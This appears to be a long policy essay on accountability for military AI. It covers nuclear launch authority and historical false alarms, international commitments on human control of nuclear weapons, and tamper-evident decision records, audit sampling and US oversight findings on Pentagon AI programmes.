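Accepting responsibility in advance would only partly help. If Hale knows she will take the blame, she has a strong reason to ask hard questions before the launch. But punishing her later wouldn't end a war, and a government at war may be reluctant to dismiss its defence minister. Champagne and Tonkens also want the person who accepts the blame to receive praise if things go well. In a crisis this could encourage gambling, because a risky strike that happened to succeed would make Hale look bold. The other government also couldn't tell from a signed promise to accept the blame whether she ordered the strike or can prevent the next one.

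Design-stage responsibility works for things that designers and approvers control, such as whether aircraft turn back if they lose their link, whether a recall order reaches every member of a swarm, and whether an update can bypass approval. Designers and approvers can't settle in advance how much risk of a mistaken strike is worth taking, because the right answer may be very different in a declared war than when two governments are about to start talks. Engineers should therefore be responsible for making the accepted level of risk adjustable, and a commander should be responsible for adjusting it.

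The moral crumple zone becomes more dangerous when the harm is escalation, because officials may have a decent reason to blame the operator. Describing the strike as one lieutenant's mistake might calm the other government by suggesting that nobody in authority wanted a fight. But if the software caused the strike, that story would be unfair to Novak and would leave the same fault in the other 11 aircraft, and a second strike would be much harder to explain.

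## Nuclear weapons as the strictest case

States control the launch of nuclear weapons more tightly than any other military action. Unlike the admiral in the radar case, the people who design nuclear chains of command must both prevent a launch that nobody properly ordered and make sure that a proper order gets through after an enemy has killed the leader or cut communications. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always work when the right person gives the order and never otherwise. An extra check usually helps prevent an improper launch but makes a proper one a little harder.

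### How an American launch order works

Kos and Gibbons (2025) recount in *A Sobering Duty* that American forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan on 19 August 1945. When President Truman learned of this, he told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. The National Security Council made the president's control formal policy in 1948. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" largely to policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. Congress could more easily limit the power by law if it rests on tradition than if it comes from the Constitution.

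The best-documented scenario is a Russian missile attack. A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. By common estimates, a president who wants to respond before the missiles land has less than ten minutes to decide.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Grounds for refusing or objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
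| Warning | Officers at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command | State how confident they are that the attack is real | The sensors disagree or have failed |
| Conference | Normally the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command | Advise the president | Any, but nobody has a veto |
| Decision | The president | Chooses a prepared option, or none | Any |
| Authentication | The duty officer at a military command centre | Asks for a code from a card that the president carries | The code is wrong |
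| Transmission | Command-centre staff | Send the crews a short coded message | The order is unlawful |
| Execution | Two officers in a missile control centre, or the crew of a submarine or bomber | Check the message and launch | The message fails the check, or the order is plainly unlawful |

Land-based missiles could leave their silos within about five minutes of the order. Nobody can abort them in flight, whereas Lieutenant Novak had that option in the radar case.

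The president can also order a first strike when there is no warning of an incoming attack. There may then be plenty of time for advice, but the president doesn't have to ask for any.

Most of the people in the table check whether an order is genuine, and only the president has to judge whether it is right. The Congressional Research Service explains that military leaders must transmit and carry out the president's order. Like all American officers, they must also refuse an illegal one, but it is hard to see how they would in practice. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, so an officer would need to explain why a plan previously judged lawful is now illegal. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have declined to proceed if he had doubts about an order's legality. When a senator asked what would happen next,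 he said he didn't know exactly.

People further down the chain of command have even less room to object. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

### What the two-person rule protects against

Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. The two officers in a missile control centre must act together, and the controls are too far apart for one person to work both sets. Five such centres share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of the system, commands from any two of the five are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews refused.

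The two-person rule is good protection against a rogue lieutenant, but it does not protect against a president's mistaken order. Both officers check only whether the message is authentic, and neither knows why the order was given.

NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* explains that the Cold War threat of sudden Soviet attack led to procedures that favour speed and leave the decision to one person. *Unchecked and Unbalanced* examines proposals to involve more people, including a requirement that Congress approve any first use. Involving more people would suit a first strike much better than a response to incoming missiles, because the United States would choose when to strike. The main objection to requiring approval from Congress is that some allies rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first if they face defeat by conventional forces, and an enemy might doubt that Congress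 would agree in time.

### Russia's Perimeter and Britain's letters

Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have nuclear briefcases, but it isn't publicly known whether either must confirm the order.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", in case an American strike killed the leaders who could order a launch. It entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the General Staff, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly over the surviving missiles and broadcast launch orders to them.

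Perimeter therefore still depended on people, although popular accounts describe it as a fully automatic doomsday machine. The Soviet leadership reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in operation, but outsiders don't know how it works now or how much people still decide.

Perimeter's designers had a serious argument for it. A leader who is sure that someone will retaliate can wait to see whether a warning is false instead of launching immediately. But the officers in the bunker would have known less than anyone else in the chain. They would have had some indicator lights, a dead telephone line and no superior to ask.

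Britain handles the same fear much more simply. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating and leaving the decision to the commander. By most accounts, a British crew needs no code from shore to launch, so Britain depends more on the crew's discipline than the United States does. The letter may be several years old when the commander reads it, and the prime minister who wrote it could not have known who had attacked or why.

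### Petrov in 1983

Stanislav Petrov, whom people often cite as proof that a human in the chain prevents disaster, had no authority to launch Soviet missiles. The familiar story that he saved the world by refusing to launch them is therefore wrong.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false, although he later said he had been only about 50 percent sure.

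He had information that the computer did not use. His staff could see no missiles on the satellite's visual display. He knew that the system had gone into service with faults, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could have waited several minutes for ground radars to confirm it, and the country's leaders would have had to decide whether to retaliate. They might well have waited. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill. So Petrov prevented a real danger, though nobody can say how large. Many of the details come from interviews he gave years later.

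He recalled that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. He said he'd had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

The ground radars were the next check on the satellite warning after Petrov. The strike in the radar case could remove that check for the other state, leaving an officer in Petrov's position with only the satellites.

### The submarine B-59 in 1962

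On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow, the heat on board was extreme, and he couldn't tell whether a war had started. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo, and two voted in favour while Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, voted against.

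The witnesses' accounts don't quite support this. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, recalled about 40 years later that Savitsky angrily ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky then talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface. Orlov didn't mention a vote. The captain of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had ever given the order. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, said the greatest danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns near it. Savitsky could easily have thought he was under attack, dived and used the torpedo.

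The officers' authority is also unclear. Their orders apparently required permission from Moscow to use the torpedo, but some participants remembered an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if the Americans attacked.

If the main elements of Orlov's account are right, one person in the chain caused the danger and another helped end it. Arkhipov could influence the captain because he held the same rank and had an independent position in the brigade. Not every submarine in the group had such an officer, so the presence of this safeguard was partly luck.

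### Eisenhower's advance delegation

President Eisenhower worried more about a surprise attack that would leave nobody able to give an order than about a hot-headed captain. In 1957 he authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. He approved detailed instructions in 1959. The government kept this secret for decades, while the public generally believed that only the president could order a nuclear strike.

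In January 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy's predecessor had delegated this authority with no expiry date, so it remained in effect when Kennedy took office. Kennedy left the delegation in force, and Johnson later revised it.

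A commander in this position might have seen little more than reports of an attack and a lost connection to Washington, and connections can fail for other reasons. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and missiles, lost contact with both NORAD and a warning radar in Greenland, and ordered its bomber crews to prepare for take-off. A bomber already flying near the radar then reported that the base was intact, and engineers traced the failure to a single communications relay in Colorado.

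No commander is known to have misused the delegated authority, and none started a war in peacetime. That is reassuring, but the situation the authority was meant for never arose, so there is little evidence of what a commander would have done after an hour without news from Washington.

These cases all come from a world that avoided nuclear war, so they can't show how often a person in the chain would prevent one. They do suggest what makes a person useful. Petrov's staff and the bomber crew had information from outside the system that raised the alarm. On B-59, Arkhipov had enough standing for an angry captain to listen to him.

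### What states have promised about AI

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this broader than most later commitments, because a warning or a list of options also informs the decision. The three governments didn't specify which actions count as critical.

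The American defence act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI in nuclear command should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons.

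On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and not legally binding, but it was the first of its kind between the two countries. Russia joined neither this statement nor the one from 2022.

A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) went further by demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out systems that autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

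A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. China, which had promised human control of launch decisions the year before, must therefore have abstained.

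The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for its 2026–27 session. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes the larger UN vote of October 2026, which was on a different resolution. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

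The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would turn part of these promises into American law by banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association notes that members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, and that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The launch ban has no legal force yet, and whether it becomes law depends on the compromise text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December.

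| Commitment | The decision to launch | Warning, planning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Human control | Human control of whatever is "critical" |
| US defence act for 2025 | Human judgement | AI allowed |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight of the whole system |
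| Senate committee bill for 2027 | No AI | No ban on AI for targeting |

### What the promises leave open

A president could keep every part of the launch decision and still depend heavily on AI. Software might select which satellite signals to show the warning officers, choose targets for the prepared options, and write the half-page summary the president reads. None of this would necessarily break a promise that a human will make the final decision.

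It is also unclear how the promises would apply to a decision made in advance. If a Russian president switched on a fully automatic version of Perimeter, he could say that a human had decided to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. A ban on AI "decisions" might not cover the system either, since a simple set of switches can launch a missile without any AI.

Nobody outside a government can check whether it keeps these promises. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer or a program wrote a warning assessment. An inspector would need access to some of a state's most secret software, and engineers could change that software the day after the visit. Resolution 80/23 calls only for voluntary information, and only where sharing it doesn't harm national security. States can still publish their procedures or describe them to each other privately, but other governments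 have to take these descriptions largely on trust.

### Is human control of the launch enough?

Many officials and legislators would focus on the launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help leaders decide faster and better but must never make the decision for them. A rule about launching is simple, and even Washington and Beijing could agree on it. It covers the step that nobody can undo, and it leaves armed forces free to use AI where it might make war less likely, for example by spotting a failing sensor or giving the president two more minutes to think.

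Others think the danger begins before the decision to launch. IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) describes the UN's position that bringing AI into nuclear command systems at all is an unacceptable risk. Gillibrand's proposal is narrower but addresses a similar concern, because a leader with only a few minutes to decide will probably choose from the options presented. Language models gave contradictory advice in simulated nuclear crises, which is a reason to be careful about who, or what, writes those options.

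Better warning software wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose a system raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days, the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the system never misses one. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 1 in 11 would be real, so most alarms would still be false. But an officer would then see a false alarm about once in 27 years instead of once in three, and might be much less willing to call the next one false.

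AI could also weaken an existing check. American procedures call for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radars, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If one program interprets the data from both, one error in that program could make them falsely agree.

The launch rule is worth having, but Petrov's case is a strong argument that it isn't enough. A state could replace him with software, pass the software's assessment straight to the leadership and still follow the rule, because he had no part in the decision to launch. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would prevent that, but it would also rule out useful tools, and the nuclear powers show no sign of accepting it. A more realistic rule would put a named officer in charge of each warning assessment, with access to the raw sensor data and the right to report that the software is wrong. That officer should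 also tell the president which parts of the warning came from software and whether anyone has confirmed them independently.

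## Keeping records and auditing the chain

Stanislav Petrov had no hand free to fill in his log during the false alarm of 1983, and people in a crisis can rarely stop to write things down. A force that wants to know later who approved an action needs equipment that records most of the facts automatically. It also needs people outside the unit to read those records, because a chain of responsibility can look complete on an organisation chart but fail the first time anyone relies on it.

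### What a decision record holds

A decision record stores evidence of who approved an action, when, on what information and under what authority. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose that military AI systems continuously add to an archive of how the system functioned, what decisions were made in what order, and what the operator entered. Commanders would use the archive for legal review and changing tactics.

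Such an archive would cover the machine and its operator well. But in the radar case, Anna Hale, the defence minister, made the most important judgement the evening before, perhaps with no AI system involved. The strike therefore needs at least two linked records, one for her approval and one for Lieutenant Novak's acceptance of the software's recommendation.

| | Hale's approval | Novak's acceptance |
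|---|---|---|
| Action | Missile attack on the coastal radar | One missile fired at that radar |
| Accountable person | Anna Hale, defence minister | Lieutenant Novak, operator |
| Source of authority | Her office | Commander Osei's standing order, for targets Hale has approved |
| Limits | This site only; 24 hours from 20:30, or until talks open | One target at a time; no launch after an order to hold |
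| Information shown | Major Lind's study of the site, including its link to missile warning | The recommendation, its score of 0.94, the radar's other functions, an unlabelled picture |
| Software version | None used | 4.1, with Dr Kaur's acceptance |
| Advice | Legal adviser: lawful. Admiral: ships at risk without it | Software: strike. Legal adviser: still lawful |
| Time taken | 2 hours 10 minutes | 82 of the 90 seconds |
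| Dissent | A foreign ministry analyst expected the owner to fear a missile attack; Hale wrote why she went ahead | Osei called the picture "poor but usable" |
| Outcome | Attack carried out the next morning | Launch at 09:15:22, hit at 09:19:22; the other side's response to follow |

The "information shown" row should hold a copy of the screen itself, because databases change. If Lind corrects the radar's entry at noon, an auditor who opens the entry that evening will see a warning that Novak may never have seen.

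Dissent is the field people are most likely to leave blank, since few officers want to be on record as objecting. One fix is to make everyone consulted choose between "agree", "disagree" and "not enough time", so that nobody mistakes a blank field for agreement. The outcome belongs in a separate entry that staff add later without changing the original. Otherwise Hale's reasons may look wiser or more foolish once everyone knows what happened next.

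Refusals and decisions to wait need records too. Without them, nobody can work out how often a crew says no.

Software can fill in most of Novak's column, but Hale has to spend some time writing. An archive like this would also be valuable to a foreign spy, because it lists what the state is afraid to hit and how quickly its officers decide. That is a good reason to encrypt it and limit who can open it. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require weapons to record how they selected targets, which would supply part of Novak's column but none of Hale's.

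### How chained hashes expose tampering

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the record afterwards. A common defence uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

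Chaining the codes works as follows:

1. The software hashes the first record.
2. It adds that hash to the second record and hashes the two together.
3. It does the same for every later record, so each hash depends on everything before it: hash *n* = H(record *n*, hash *n* − 1).
4. At set times, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general.
5. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the deposited copy.

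Suppose someone deletes the legal adviser's objection to a strike from record 41. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5e0a | 5e0a |
| 41 | c7d2 | 19fb |
| 42 | 83b6 | f04c |
| 43, deposited with the inspector general | a915 | 2d7e |

The last hash no longer matches the deposited one, so the auditor knows that something changed.

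The outside copy is essential because a person who controls the log can alter a record and recalculate every later hash in less than a second, leaving a chain that is internally consistent. Records made since the last deposit can still be changed this way without detection. At 1,000 decisions a day, an hourly deposit leaves up to about 42 records exposed, while a deposit every minute usually leaves one or none.

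A hash chain can't show that a record was true when someone wrote it. If Novak enters "checked second picture" without looking at it, the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also can't show who was at the keyboard, which takes a digital signature and some confidence that people don't share passwords. It can't reveal a decision that nobody entered, so an auditor needs an independent count. If the aircraft left with 24 missiles and came back with 23, and the log contains no launch, the log is wrong. A hash mismatch doesn't restore the original text, so someone has to keep a second copy of the records.

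Data can also change before it reaches the log. Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, collects data from 437 systems. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's AI office had not put in place several required controls between Advana and the systems that feed it. The finding doesn't show that anyone altered data, but a hash applied after the transfer can't detect earlier changes.

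A hash also doesn't disclose the record, so a ministry could deposit hashes with a court, or even a neutral government, without giving away secrets, and years later prove that the file it releases is the original. The ministry should add random characters to each record before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short entry such as "strike approved", hash the guess and see whether it matches.

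### Traceability is not accountability

Even a perfect log doesn't make anyone accountable for a strike. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that traceability is a technical property of a system, while accountability is a moral and legal condition that applies only to people. The 2026 chapter comes from the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii.

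People under stress have always made decisions that are hard to reconstruct, and Filler thinks AI systems can often leave better evidence than a frightened officer's memory. Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not to the technology. The argument is convincing about what a system received, what it recommended and when, but less so about why it made that recommendation, because a log of a neural network's inputs and outputs doesn't show how the network weighed the inputs.

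The chapter also warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores, layers of computation and procedural checks can let leaders feel that a strike was technically authorised, and so not quite their own act. A decision record could easily become another such layer if Hale comes to feel that filling in every field has settled the decision for her.

According to Filler, leaders who claim they lacked knowledge or control also shift accountability onto their subordinates, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. This is easier when logs cover only the operator, so records need to cover senior people's decisions in as much detail as Novak's.

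Filler's model of accountability is the navy captain who loses her command after a collision that happened while she was asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act well without her. This standard gives commanders a strong incentive to train people properly, but it could also tempt Rear Admiral Brandt to keep near misses out of the log if he expects to lose his post however careful he has been. A force can reduce that temptation by treating near misses much more leniently when they are reported honestly than when they are hidden.

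Whatever standard an audit uses, someone with the power to reward, correct or punish has to receive it and respond by a fixed date. Otherwise, unresolved findings accumulate. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) covers recommendations on AI policy that remain open from five earlier reports, the oldest from August 2023.

### The paper test and the rebuild test

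The simplest audit is done on paper. An auditor goes through the list of reserved actions and writes down who can approve each one today. Each action should have exactly one approver, with a named deputy for when that person is out of reach. The auditor also checks that the approver still holds the post and that no delegation has expired. Some of the people named may not know what they are responsible for, so the auditor should also phone them all to ask, which takes an afternoon.

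A Pentagon programme outside AI shows how a large organisation can fail this test. In 2022 the department adopted a plan of 133 actions for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the plan's steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for the actions until December 2024, in the plan's final year. Even then, some entries listed only "combatant commands", and the inspector general counted ten such commands.

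The rebuild test checks whether the records would be useful after a disaster. Auditors pick decisions at random and give the records of each one to two people who had no part in it. Working separately and without phoning anyone, each person writes down who approved the action, under what authority, what the approver saw and when. The auditors compare the two accounts with each other and with outside evidence such as radio recordings. A decision fails the test if any answer is missing or wrong.

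If auditors test 60 decisions and find no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 5%. If 5% of all the decisions were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The exact limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 decisions without a fault.

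| Decisions tested | Fault rate is below this if auditors find none | Fault rate is below this if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A rate just below 5% may not be much comfort. At 1,000 decisions a day, it would allow nearly 50 faulty ones every day.

The sample also has to suit the question. If 5% of decisions are reserved actions, a sample of 60 from the whole day's work will include only about three of them. It makes more sense to test all 50 reserved decisions and sample the rest. The arithmetic holds only if the auditors draw the sample themselves from a complete list, because a squadron that chose the files could leave out those with problems.

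### Planted errors and suspicious patterns

In the live test, trainers slip false recommendations into exercises and count how many the staff reject. The test is meant to show whether people would stop a bad strike, which even good records can't establish. Trainers should never run it in real operations, with live weapons.

Some planted errors can be simple, such as a lighthouse that the software has labelled as a radar. In others, the software should label the object correctly, but the strike should still be a mistake. For example, the target might be a real radar that also feeds a missile-warning system, or Hale's approval might have expired an hour earlier. A crew that has practised only with mislabelled objects may never learn to look for these other errors.

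If staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their score is 70%, but their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval, by the Wilson method). They may be catching fewer than half of all errors, which a commander told only "70%" might not realize. If the same staff catch 17 of 20 next year, the improvement could easily be luck. Catching 140 of 200 would also give a score of 70%, but would narrow the range to between 63% and 76%.

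Reaching 200 errors is hard because they have to be fairly rare in the exercise, or the crew will be far more alert than it would be at work. At one error in every 50 recommendations, the exercise needs 10,000 recommendations to include 200 errors. Combining results from several crews helps, though it can hide a very bad crew among good ones.

Trainers also have to count correct recommendations that staff wrongly reject. A crew that rejects every recommendation will catch 20 errors out of 20, but it may also reject a system's correct identification of an airliner.

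For the pattern test, auditors look at approval times and refusal rates across all the records. They might find that an officer typically approves requests in 11 seconds, although the file takes 40 seconds to open. Refusal rates are most useful when compared with an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. If later checks show that 20% of recommended targets were false, a crew that refused 2% of recommendations stopped at most a tenth of the false ones.

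Comparing people is harder, because an unusual record may come from luck or from easier targets. Suppose operators refuse 4% of recommendations on average, and one of them has refused none of 150. A typical operator would have a 0.96¹⁵⁰, or about 0.2%, chance of doing this. But in a force with 50 typical operators who each handle 150 recommendations, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will have such a record. The operator may also have worked nights, when only the easiest targets came up. An unusual record is therefore only a reason to read the files and talk to the person.

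### Who can do the auditing

Inspectors general are well placed to run the paper and rebuild tests because they work inside a ministry but outside the chain of command. American law also gives the Pentagon's inspector general access to the people and materials the office judges necessary.

Test offices are better suited to the live test. The main American one, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. To audit a chain of responsibility, it would have to test the crew and its commanders along with the equipment.

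Military lawyers can reread a sample of legal advice to check that it used facts from outside the software. These reviewers should come from another command, since most people are reluctant to find fault with close colleagues. They also need some job security. Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force in February 2025, which probably made their successors less willing to object.

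Legislatures can require these records and audits, fund them and ask for the results. In a letter of 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth six questions about the coming changes to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). They covered friendly fire caused by weapons or targeting software, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for such weapons, had staff working on civilian harm. The questions are sensible, but Gallego did not ask who would be accountable for a strike or how another state might respond to one. A single senator also can't force a secretary to reply.

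Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is independent of the Pentagon and publishes much of its work. Most of what the public knows about the oversight of American military AI in 2026 comes from GAO.

### What auditors have found about military AI

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the department's adoption of AI and also oversees whether it does so responsibly. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI.

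Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises more of GAO's findings. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still has no charter setting out members' duties or how often they should meet. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem, but the AI office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured.

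GAO also asked ten military services, commands and agencies about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards doing so. But four said that no requirements for their AI use matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

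Ten cases are too few to say much about 378, and GAO says its survey doesn't generalise. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The rebuild test would also take individual strikes and try to find out who had approved them, whereas GAO examined programmes.

Another GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons systematically when they buy AI. All four agreed. Until the requirement is in place, the next buyer may not hear about a fault that a unit discovers in its targeting software.

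The findings on targeting are mostly secret. In February 2026 the DoD Inspector General listed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven. Maven finds objects in imagery, and American forces used it in the war with Iran. The whole report is classified, with no redacted version, so the public can't tell whether its findings are reassuring.

### Fewer people to check

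In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to drop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated other work, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of which land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Of which cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

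The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Posts were cut proportionally more, so each remaining person has more to cover. GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the staff who assess individual programmes said they now had more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

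In February 2026 the Pentagon test office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on one fast-track route for fielding new equipment, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use that route to avoid some tests, though nobody has shown that they do. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) followed up GAO's review with a letter.

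The civilian-harm programme lost more. Its protection centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon document cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The Army also stopped paying for a data platform that would have standardised reports of civilian harm and was on track for first use in October 2025. In May 2026 the American commander in charge of the war with Iran said that the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned platform could have helped to verify them.

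The department disputed parts of the inspector general's account and declined to produce a plan for complying with the law on civilian casualties, so the recommendation to produce one is unresolved. Some of the programme may return, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* reports that the worst-affected departmental offices had 21–35% fewer staff than two years earlier, though these may not include the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's office has continued to publish critical reports.

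*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) also cites current and former officials who said the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. If they are right, more people are making decisions that should be checked, with fewer people available to check them.

The shortage extends to Britain, where a 2026 defence ministry review found that the ministry's systems for tracking and investigating civilian harm were variously missing, out of use or unsuited to modern war, according to Ceasefire's *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response*.

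The Pentagon's argument for speed is much weaker against audits than against approvals, because auditing past decisions doesn't delay new ones. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for a wartime footing, and a slow review can leave troops without a weapon they need. But two people could try to reconstruct 60 past decisions from their records without delaying any strikes.

### Secrecy, self-audit and gaming

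Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of reserved targets would help an enemy. But secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it serves. Auditors need security clearances and secure workspace. The test office lost some of its secure workspace in the reorganisation, and the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. After an audit, a ministry can publish the result without the details. For example, reporting that auditors tested 60 decisions and found two faults would reveal almost nothing about the targets. The full report should go to a legislative committee in closed session, with a date for reviewing whether it still has to be secret.

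Self-audits can be unreliable, even though the people who run a system usually know it best. The civilian-harm plan relied on offices to report their own progress, and an official told the inspector general that the resulting data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports against documents, but the inspector general could not confirm this from the tracking tool.

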